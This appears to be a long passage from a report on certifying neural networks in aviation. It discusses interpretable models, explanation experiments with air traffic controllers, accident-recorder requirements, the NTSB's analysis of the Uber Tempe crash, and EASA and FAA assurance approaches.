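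That is persuasive for identifying birds, but in a runway detector whose concept list omits the approach lights, the extra neurons could respond to the lights while every displayed concept was correct. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but considers them a problem of neural networks in general. A certifier has to deal with them either way. Banning the extra neurons could also be dangerous if the detector then missed more runways. Lipton similarly warns about sacrificing predictive power for transparency in medicine.

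Completing the list may be impossible. *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (2026) objects that concept models assume people can put every useful visual feature into words. Developers turned to machine learning for runway detection because they could not describe every such feature.

An auditor has several ways to look for leakage:

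- Compare the network's accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts any surplus as leakage, unless the design openly includes a side channel.
- Shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the pictures, and retrain. If the network still gives good answers, it must be getting information past the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test along with another and found strong leakage in one existing design and no sign of it in its own.
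- Change the concepts by hand and check that the answer responds. This matters because a leakage score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

Prototype networks can explain a classification without words. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a new image with learned examples and adds up the evidence. It might identify a runway because one patch resembles the painted stripes in a training image. Rudin, a co-author, considers these comparisons real explanations because they are part of the calculation. For photographs of birds, *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) reports that ProtoPNet's accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's on cropped pictures and 3 points lower on full ones.

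These figures may overstate ProtoPNet's accuracy. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that ProtoPNet's published code let accuracy on the test images influence training. The resemblance a person sees may also differ from the one the network measures. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that ProtoPNet mainly learned low-level image characteristics instead of meaningful parts of objects. In two examples from *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), a version of ProtoPNet built on a newer type of network responded mostly to the background.

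An auditor can check whether a prototype matches the same part of the object across pictures. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) scored networks on this and found that more accurate ones generally scored higher, which gives some support to Rudin. Sensor data have received less attention. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) arranged prototypes in a decision tree and needed about a tenth as many, but left wave patterns in sensor readings for future work.

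### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, but that a less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned a rule that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

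Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers asked the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that relied on the pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent these patients home without the treatment that had been saving them.

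The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but rejected them because nobody knew what other dangerous patterns they had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with an additive model that also allowed for some pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each f is a graph that a doctor can inspect. The model scored 0.858 at ranking patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best of the less readable methods tested scored 0.849. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain that the original project had missed. The heart rate graph showed that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

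Such a model is easy to correct. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and the asthma term subtracts 0.3. The predicted risk falls to about 8%. If doctors redraw the graph so that asthma adds 0.3 instead, it rises to about 13%. But they have to choose the new value from medical knowledge, since the data do not contain it.

The model gives a complete causal explanation of its own output, because anyone can calculate how changing "asthma" from no to yes would change the predicted risk, but it does not explain the disease causally. The inputs did not include the treatment patients received in hospital, so studying the graphs could not have revealed why asthmatic patients survived. The doctors identified this treatment as the probable cause. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, mentions that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner, and that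 collecting the correct data would be unethical, presumably because researchers would have had to withhold treatment from some of them.

Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on what the model is used for. An insurer needs P(death | asthma) under normal care, and *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unedited model a good one for that purpose. A hospital deciding whether to admit someone needs P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), which the data could not provide because so few asthmatic patients stayed at home.

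An engineer could also have changed the asthma input of a neural network and seen the predicted risk fall. Testing each of the 46 inputs in turn is easy, but there are 1,035 pairs and many more combinations of three or more. The additive model has only 56 terms, so people can look at all of them, including those nobody suspected of a problem.

### Weights, paperwork and overload

People can publish a large network's weights without anyone understanding the network, which is one objection to transparency. But Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that are only secret. COMPAS seems to be only secret, since its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company released it. Even a network that no one understands is worth giving to a certifier in working form, because the certifier can then change the inputs and run it independently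 of the applicant.

Applicants can also complete disclosure paperwork without revealing important problems. The Alan Turing Institute lists six types of explanation, most with separate items for process and outcome, and an applicant could fill in every heading without mentioning that the runway lights were on in every training image. Certifiers can reduce this risk by asking for facts that could count against the applicant, such as the number of unlit runways in the data, instead of a statement that the data are representative. They should also be able to inspect the underlying material. Researchers discovered the problem with ProtoPNet's test images by reading its code, and could not have found it from a reported accuracy figure.

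Too much information can hide what matters. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. No doctor could study all the terms, so the researchers sorted them by their contribution to one patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 were relevant. Certifiers need a different order, because sorting by average importance would put a term that matters in only a few cases near the bottom. One measure the researchers suggest is the largest contribution a term could make for any patient, which would move a rare but serious hazard towards the top.

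## Do explanations help operators and accident investigators?

A pilot on an approach has much less time to read an explanation than a certifier or an accident investigator. An airliner typically descends about 12 feet a second on its way to the runway, so at 200 feet the pilot has less than 20 seconds before touchdown. An investigator who studies the same approach afterwards has no such deadline, and a certifier with too much to read can take another month.

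### What EASA expects of an explanation for a pilot

EASA proposes five attributes for judging an explanation given to an end user: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Suppose the runway detector is guiding an automatic landing while the pilot monitors, and the detector loses the runway at 200 feet.

An explanation is understandable if the pilot perceives it correctly, grasps it in the context of the task and can act on it. The message "Runway lost" in red letters would probably meet this definition, but "Confidence 0.41" would not, because the pilot would have to work out whether 0.41 is dangerous.

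A relevant explanation must help the pilot assess whether the system's decision is appropriate. EASA's examples of relevant information include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, the sources of its data and the features of the situation it took into account. "Approach lights not detected" is relevant because the pilot can check it by looking out of the window.

EASA expects the level of abstraction, meaning the amount of detail in an explanation, to depend on the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and the user's trust in the system, since people who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation. It is plausible that people behave this way, but designing for it is risky because a pilot who trusts the detector too much most needs the detail that would reveal a mistake.

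EASA accepts that in a time-critical situation there may be "no need or benefit" in real-time explanations. Training can explain some of the system's behaviour beforehand, which the agency calls latent explainability. A pilot who has learned that the detector performs poorly on unlit runways can interpret its sudden loss of a runway without further explanation. The system should still announce in advance any action that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, and provide further details on request.

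Validity is the only one of the five attributes that concerns whether an explanation is true, and the only one for which EASA suggests no means of compliance. An applicant could test the others largely by watching pilots use the display. But the explanation "approach lights not detected" could pass all those tests even if a smear on the camera lens had caused the detector to lose the runway. To check validity, engineers have to experiment on the detector itself.

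Two further objectives are that users have procedures for responding to warnings from the monitors of operating conditions and confidence, and that they learn of unsafe conditions early enough to act.

### Experiments with air traffic controllers

Most of the aviation evidence comes from air traffic controllers rather than pilots. Three projects in SESAR, the European research programme on air traffic management, gave controllers automated advice on "conflicts", where aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other.

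*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues in the MAHALO project, reports an experiment with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyses the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, which showed the researchers how that person preferred to separate aircraft. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to supervise an automated agent that handled the routine traffic and suggested a new heading for one aircraft in each conflict. The suggestion matched the controller's own habits, matched the group's, or came from an algorithm that aimed for safe separation and short detours.

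The researchers also varied how much information the display showed. The simplest version showed only a line for the new heading. A fuller version added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would bring the aircraft too close together. The fullest version also stated in words the distance the advice was meant to keep between the aircraft. Every controller worked through all nine combinations of advice and display in two traffic scenarios.

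Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond more favourably to advice when they saw more of the reasoning. They found no significant overall effect, and responses were slightly less favourable when more was shown. Their explanation is that controllers who see the intended distance can compare it with the one they prefer. In one scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose habits were close to the algorithm's typically left its planned separation unchanged, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

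The researchers conclude that designers should use explanations to help people decide whether advice suits the situation, which it sometimes will not, rather than to increase acceptance. This conclusion is sensible, although the comparison of habits used groups of only seven or nine people and many statistical tests. None of the advice was designed to be wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether fuller displays help controllers catch errors.

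The ARTIMATION project used a genetic algorithm to resolve conflicts between aircraft. The algorithm generates many candidate sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best and recombines them. For *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues recruited 21 people, about half experienced controllers and the rest students close to finishing their training. Participants watched a 45-second simulation of a conflict and then saw the algorithm's solution for 30 to 60 seconds in one of three forms. One display showed only the solution. Another added a heat map of the paths the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. The third was a storyboard that went through the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment the controller could still act. Participants then drew their own solution and rated their agreement with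 several statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
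| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I would like to use the tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

The heat map and storyboard were meant to show why the algorithm chose its solution, but participants thought they understood this equally well without them. They also found the solution itself harder to understand when it came with an explanation. Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary. The data only weakly support anything more specific. Nearly all the averages are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that they cover about nine people rather than 21. With nine people, the difference between the average confidence ratings of 2.89 and 3.22 is a total of three rating points.

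In the TAPAS project, operational staff gave their views on two air traffic management prototypes during two three-day simulations in Spain. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, describe one tool for planning traffic a day ahead and another for resolving conflicts in real time. The planning tool used a neural network and a decision tree that imitated the network and supplied explanations. Planners found the explanations appropriate but sometimes obscure, and thought the step-by-step detail would be more useful for training and certification than for daily work. They already relied on an algorithm for allocating delays because it solved their problem, even though it was a black box to them.

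The conflict tool did not explain its reasoning. It listed each conflict, the time remaining and a ranked set of possible instructions to the aircraft. Controllers said this was enough, and that they would prefer to see a single solution by default. They tended to accept solutions that differed from their own as long as these resolved the conflict. Both groups were more interested in a solution's consequences than in how the system had found it.

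Valle and colleagues also made the conflict tool malfunction while it was acting on its own. The controllers noticed in every run and took over, but they worried that years of passive monitoring would erode the skills needed to do so. The project did not compare groups with and without explanations, so its findings are informed opinions about the tools rather than measurements of the effects of explanations.

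People who have not yet worked with such a tool may ask for more explanation. For *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust*, Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos surveyed 34 specialists, including controllers, airport staff and software developers. Respondents wanted explanations based on the main factors behind a solution, with specific examples and pictures. They also wanted to know when the system was likely to perform badly, which instructors could cover in training without explaining any single output.

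### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

Making people more likely to accept advice improves safety only when the advice is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran studies on three data sets in which people made decisions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together could be more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

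Bansal and colleagues also point out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team. In that situation, anything that makes people defer to the AI will raise their average score. But the average score is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a runway detector's advice to continue or abandon the approach is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, and pilots respond as follows.

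| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 900) | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 100) | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| Good decisions in total | 780 | 850 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40 | 60 |

The explanation increases the number of good decisions by 70, but pilots also accept wrong advice 50% more often. Accepting wrong advice to land could destroy the aircraft, whereas rejecting correct advice to land uses some fuel and requires another approach. Reporting only the total number of good decisions would therefore make the explanation look like a success without showing the increase in the more dangerous error.

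Seeing how a model works may make its mistakes harder to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Only some participants could see how the model calculated its predictions. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But participants who could see the model's calculations were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

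Neither study tested pilots or controllers, who are trained to question their instruments. MAHALO suggests that this training matters, because fuller displays did not make its controllers more compliant. The information displayed may also have mattered. A controller has a professional opinion about how far apart two aircraft should be and can immediately compare it with the advice's target distance. Few pilots could judge a heat map of a runway image in the same way.

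An applicant could settle the question for a particular display by including wrong advice in simulator trials and calculating

P(accept | advice right) − P(accept | advice wrong)

both with and without the explanation. In the example above, the difference falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so the explanation has made pilots worse at telling good advice from bad. This would be a direct test of whether an explanation is relevant by EASA's definition, since the pilot is supposed to use it to assess the decision. Questionnaires about trust or understanding cannot replace it.

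### What a recorder has to keep

Investigators depend on what the aircraft recorded. EASA expects recording to start automatically no later than the AI system does, and to continue for as long as the system operates. Investigators must be able to determine from the data the order of inputs and outputs, and identify any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident.

Investigators must also be able to tell when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down, so EASA suggests that applicants may need to record voices or take images of the user's workstation. An aircraft's crash-resistant memory has to hold its data for long periods without power. The applicant should supply tools and documentation for converting the data into a form people can analyse. The recorder does not have to be part of the AI system, and the agency often prefers a separate one.

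These requirements are hard to meet when the input comes from a camera. At two million pixels, one byte per pixel and ten pictures a second, an uncompressed greyscale recording takes up 20 megabytes a second, or 72 gigabytes an hour. Compressed video would be much smaller, but compression alters pixel values, which might change the network's response. An applicant who wants to compress the recordings would have to show that the detector gives the same outputs on the compressed pictures as on the originals.

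To run the detector again, investigators also need the exact version of its weights and of the software that prepares the images. If the detector uses earlier images to track the runway, they need its stored state too. With only a log of final outputs, investigators could see when the detector lost the runway but could not run any experiments.

### Changing one thing and running the approach again

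With a complete recording, the investigator of the unlit approach can test a suspected cause in a few steps:

1. Run the frozen detector on the recorded pictures and check that it reproduces the recorded outputs. If it does not, the recording or the software version is wrong, and the experiment should stop there.
2. Add the approach lights to the pictures and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Run the detector again. If it now finds the runway, the missing lights made the difference to this output.
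4. Repeat the test with lights of different brightness, and with some other bright object in their place, in case the network is responding to the editing.

Such a test cannot reveal what the camera failed to capture. It also cannot explain why the training images contained no unlit runways, or why the company approved the detector without testing it on such runways. Investigators find those causes in documents and interviews.

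Replay also becomes less reliable once the changed output would have changed the flight. If the detector had found the runway earlier, the aircraft would have followed a slightly different path and the camera would have taken different pictures. The recorded pictures no longer apply, so the investigator has to simulate the rest of the approach and make assumptions about the aircraft, the weather and the crew.

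### What the logs revealed in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and an operator was in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and a table in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the system's classification of the woman changed. The classifications were based mostly on data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

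| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
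| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The system had detected her in plenty of time, but it kept failing to predict where she was going. To work out an object's speed, software needs at least two positions:

speed = (later position − earlier position) / time between them

Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore registered a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects with no history, which it usually treated as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough, the system treated her as travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

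The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, as designed, held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The system gave the operator no alert when the delay began. It was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could only soften a collision. After the delay, it therefore sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

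The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of the impact speed under different braking rules. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to 5 m/s³. If the system had braked at once within these limits, the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph on impact. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, and brakes that responded instantly, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Raising the limit alone would have made almost no difference, because the delay would have used up nearly all the time. An investigator who changed only one rule at a time could therefore have underestimated the effect of both.

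Recordings also helped investigators check the operator's account. She told them she had been looking at the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. Video showed her looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

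### Causes beyond the network

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It traced all three failures to Uber's poor safety culture. The pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

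All of these causes lie outside a network's weights. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators knew from experience that people crossed it away from crosswalks. Months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other.

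Volvo simulated what its systems would have done in 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the successful cases, braking gave her time to walk out of the way, so the result depends on how she would have walked, which no log could record. Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In a physical test by Thatcham Research in Britain, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the same model of car stopped in time or slowed down considerably, which supports the general conclusion.

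Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. The result is evidence for the new software, but it does not isolate a cause, because the company had changed several things at once. To find out whether keeping the earlier positions would have been enough, engineers would have had to run the March software with only that change.

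The investigation did not, however, establish what in the sensor data made the classification switch back and forth. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to her crossing away from a crosswalk. In another, it separates recognising a pedestrian from expecting one to cross, and says only that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. The bicycle is an obvious possible cause, and engineers could have tested this by removing the bicycle from the recorded data and running the classifier again.

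The investigators could make their safety recommendations without an answer, because they held that Uber should have expected such errors and protected people from them. But a manufacturer with the same classifier in thousands of cars would need to know who else it might fail to recognise. The investigators were also helped by having a readable record of the system's classification, predicted path and planned action at each step. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, they would have had only the images and the commands, and would have had to work out what happened in between by experiment.

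## Can a neural network be certified on its behaviour without being explained?

A certifier who cannot get a usable explanation of a neural network can still ask for behavioural evidence, meaning tests, statistical bounds and proofs that show what the network does but not why. The FAA has already agreed to rely mostly on such evidence for one minor function. Neither the FAA nor EASA has an accepted way to do so for the most dangerous functions.

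### Checking the learning instead of the code

EASA's main substitute for line-by-line checking is called learning assurance. It requires applicants to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, such as a wrong label, a set of images without snow, or a training run that ended too early. Engineers can look for all of these without knowing what any weight means.

For the runway detector, the W-shaped process would go roughly as follows:

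1. Engineers write the requirements, such as how many pixels a reported runway corner may be from its true position, and declare the ODD.
2. They collect and label images, then divide them into a set for training, a set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that they keep aside.
3. They train the network and freeze the version they prefer.
4. They measure its performance on the test set and try it on disturbed images.
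5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They test the converted detector in the complete system, against the requirements from the first step.

The fifth step can introduce new errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers train networks on powerful machines, while aircraft computers are much more limited. Engineers may therefore round the weights to save memory, which can shift a corner by a few pixels. EASA wants them to document every such change and show that it does not degrade the model. Checking the software and chip separately would not be enough, because both could work perfectly while running a slightly different network from the one that passed the tests.

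Applicants must also define what counts as good data, check the data against that definition, and record how they produced each version of the model, from the raw images to the final training run. Engineers can then trace a strange output back to a batch of images or a change in the training settings. This restores some traceability, but only between the model and its data, not between individual weights and requirements.

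The test images have to differ substantially from the training images. A camera that takes ten pictures a second during a landing approach produces a thousand nearly identical images in under two minutes. If developers put half of them in the training set and half in the test set, a network that had memorised the approach would score very well. They can avoid this by using some airports only for testing.

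### Bounds and disturbances

One of EASA's objectives for the learning process, LM-04, calls for bounds on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the model can be on new data than on the data developers have. A textbook version of such a bound holds with probability 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The number of independent training examples is n, and M is the number of models that training could have produced. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, M = 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. With a million images and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 3.3, so the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at most 330 percentage points above the training error, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A network with 1,000 weights and ten million examples gets a bound of about 3.3 percentage points, which is meaningful but still far too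 loose for a limit of one error in 10,000. Tighter bounds exist, but for large networks they also remain well above the error rates that aviation requires.

A separate test set gives a much better bound, because developers fix the model before they see the results, so M is 1 and the size of the network doesn't matter. If the network has no failures on 30,000 independent images, developers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000, as they could for a circuit. But the claim only covers images drawn from the same distribution as the test images.

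Robustness tests cover small disturbances, such as noise, blur, a dirty lens or a change in brightness. Engineers choose the largest disturbance ε that the detector should tolerate and check that

|f(x + d) − f(x)| stays small for every disturbance d no larger than ε

Checking every disturbance is difficult because there are so many. If each point in a greyscale image of 100 by 100 points can stay the same or become one step brighter or darker, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible disturbances. Tests can sample a few million of them, so engineers need a proof to cover them all.

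### Declared conditions in place of a trace

EASA separates the operational domain (OD) of the whole system from the more detailed operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component. An OD might include night landings on paved runways in visibility above two kilometres. The ODD would add conditions that affect the camera, such as glare, contrast and the angle of the sun. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out processes and formal notation for specifying both, where earlier aviation practice was less formal.

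The ODD allows a different check from linking requirements to code. The certifier traces the detector's purpose to the conditions in which it has to work, and then to the images and test results for each condition. If the ODD has five conditions with four values each, there are 1,024 combinations, and the certifier can count the images for each one. A combination without images is like a line of code that no test has run.

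The comparison fails because code is a complete list of what the computer will do, whereas an ODD includes only the conditions somebody thought of. If nobody listed the approach lights as a condition, all 1,024 combinations may have plenty of images without any image showing an unlit runway. The ODD also doesn't describe how the network uses the image, so it can't distinguish a detector that relies on the lights from one that relies on the edge lines. EASA's word "proxy" is therefore fair.

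### How dangerous a function EASA will consider

In Issue 02, EASA initially excludes levels A and B, along with the equivalent levels for air traffic control. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labelled answers, it allows only level D. EASA says it set these limits because there is little operational experience with its guidance and there is not yet an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It promises to revisit the limits as experience grows.

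EASA also rules out lowering the level for items within a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a network must meet the full rigour of its assigned level, even if it is only a small part of a larger system.

It is uncertain whether Proposed Issue 03 will change the exclusion. EASA's June 2026 announcement describes new techniques and more autonomous systems but does not mention assurance levels. The agency's September paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities calls for evidence in proportion to the risk but does not mention assurance levels either. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports a change that would let EASA lower the assurance level it requires by one step if an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum, and a special EASA board would decide each case.

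If levels A and B otherwise remain closed, this might allow a function that would normally be at level B. Suppose a detector prevents five accidents for every one it causes. Rejecting it because no one can explain the accidents it causes would lead to more deaths. But the applicant first has to show that the ratio is five to one, which takes evidence about rare events, where behavioural evidence is weakest. The draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights without controlling anything, so that engineers can compare its outputs with what happened.

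### What the FAA says about explanations

In the United States, the FAA has said little about explainability. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, begins with the same problem as EASA's work. The agency writes that conventional methods "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design", and such explanations do not readily extend to AI. EASA responded by defining explainability and writing objectives for it. The FAA does not define it and mentions it only in half a sentence, among the subjects for further research.

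The FAA's plan relies on existing rules, which require a manufacturer to show that a system performs its intended function and that any failures are acceptably rare or harmless. The rules do not prescribe how the system should work internally. The agency treats a trained model as a mathematical function. Engineers first have to show that this function does what the aircraft needs, and then that ordinary software and hardware carry it out correctly. The second task is familiar, and for the first the agency suggests extensive stress tests of the model, followed by tests of the complete system and aircraft.

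The FAA is also exploring a more general framework with NASA, based on three "overarching properties". Intent means that the developers have correctly understood what the system should do, correctness means that the system does it, and innocuity means that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Conventional software can also behave in unintended ways, and its certifiers rely on traceability and coverage to address this. Stress tests can find harmful behaviour but cannot show that none is left.

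The FAA stresses that pilots should still understand the system's modes, normal operation and malfunctions, but it treats this as a matter of design and training under existing human factors rules. It also avoids describing AI as a colleague or speaking of "trust" in it, because that could make it unclear who is responsible. A company remains responsible for its design even if none of its staff can explain the network's weights.

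According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's later meetings with industry produced a list of six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence.

| Characteristic | What the applicant would show for a runway detector |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely reported corners match the labelled ones |
| Behaviour | What it does inside the ODD, and what it does outside |
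| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be on new approaches |
| Level of confidence | How sure the statistics allow anyone to be about its outputs |
| Sensitivity | How much an output changes when the input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the images cover all valid inputs |

None of these is an explanation, but sensitivity comes close to one because measuring it requires intervening on the input. An applicant who measured sensitivity to the approach lights, not just to small changes in single pixels, would discover that the detector depends on the lights.

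The FAA's definition of intended behaviour is less helpful because it covers whatever the model does inside its ODD and excludes whatever it does outside. Relying on the approach lights would therefore be intended behaviour if the ODD included only lit runways, even though nobody intended it. Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that, under the Roadmap's principle against personifying AI, certification will require decisions that can be traced to requirements and that people can understand or oversee. But the Roadmap's passage on that principle is about responsibility and training, and elsewhere the FAA says that the weights of a large network cannot be traced to requirements.

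The Roadmap schedules drafts of two policy documents for the end of 2024 and papers on particular uses for early 2026, but gives no date for formal guidance. It also proposes an industry standard, again without a date, for validating "black-box" algorithms. The standard would apply to "some learned AI", which implies that the FAA expects testing a model from outside to be enough in certain cases. In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for the most critical functions might be possible in three to five years.

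### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA prefers to learn from real projects, and Collins Aerospace supplied an early one with its Recommended Cruise Level function, a level D altitude adviser. An algorithm can work out the best altitude, but it takes a lot of computing, so Collins trained a compact neural network instead. Bezzecchi and two colleagues, including Darren Cofer of Collins, give the fullest account and say that the function was deliberately chosen for a low-risk trial.

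The FAA and Collins settled the approach in an issue paper, the American counterpart to EASA's Certification Review Item. Collins first sent the agency a description of the network's architecture, intended use and ODD. It explained where the training data came from, how engineers selected and prepared them, and which tools and settings they used in training. It also supplied test results on the network's accuracy and reliability. The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules, and the FAA approved the issue paper. The agreement covers several of the agency's minimum standards for equipment. It settles how to show compliance but does not approve a finished product.

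Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention analysing neurons or mapping influential inputs. Their description of the data and training counts as transparency, and the test results are behavioural evidence. Together these took the place of an explanation. The requirements on the network were not loosened, even though it was just one part of a larger piece of software.

Three features of the case made this easier. Because the network replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can in principle run that algorithm on as many inputs as they like and compare the answers. The inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, so the ODD is easy to write down. And the result of a poor recommendation is usually some wasted fuel. None of this is true of the runway detector. No algorithm can calculate where the runway is in an arbitrary photograph, which is why developers need the network.

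The FAA's list of typical applications reflects this difference. It includes networks that replace equations too slow to solve in flight, networks that recognise features in images, and networks that interpret an aircraft's surroundings. The Collins function is of the first kind, so it is a weak precedent for the other two.

### An industry standard for levels C and D

A manufacturer that sells aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic would like to prepare its evidence once. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, was formed in 2019 and has been working on ARP6983/ED-324 for this purpose. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), by August 2025 the committee had published a taxonomy and a statement of concerns about machine learning, but not the standard.

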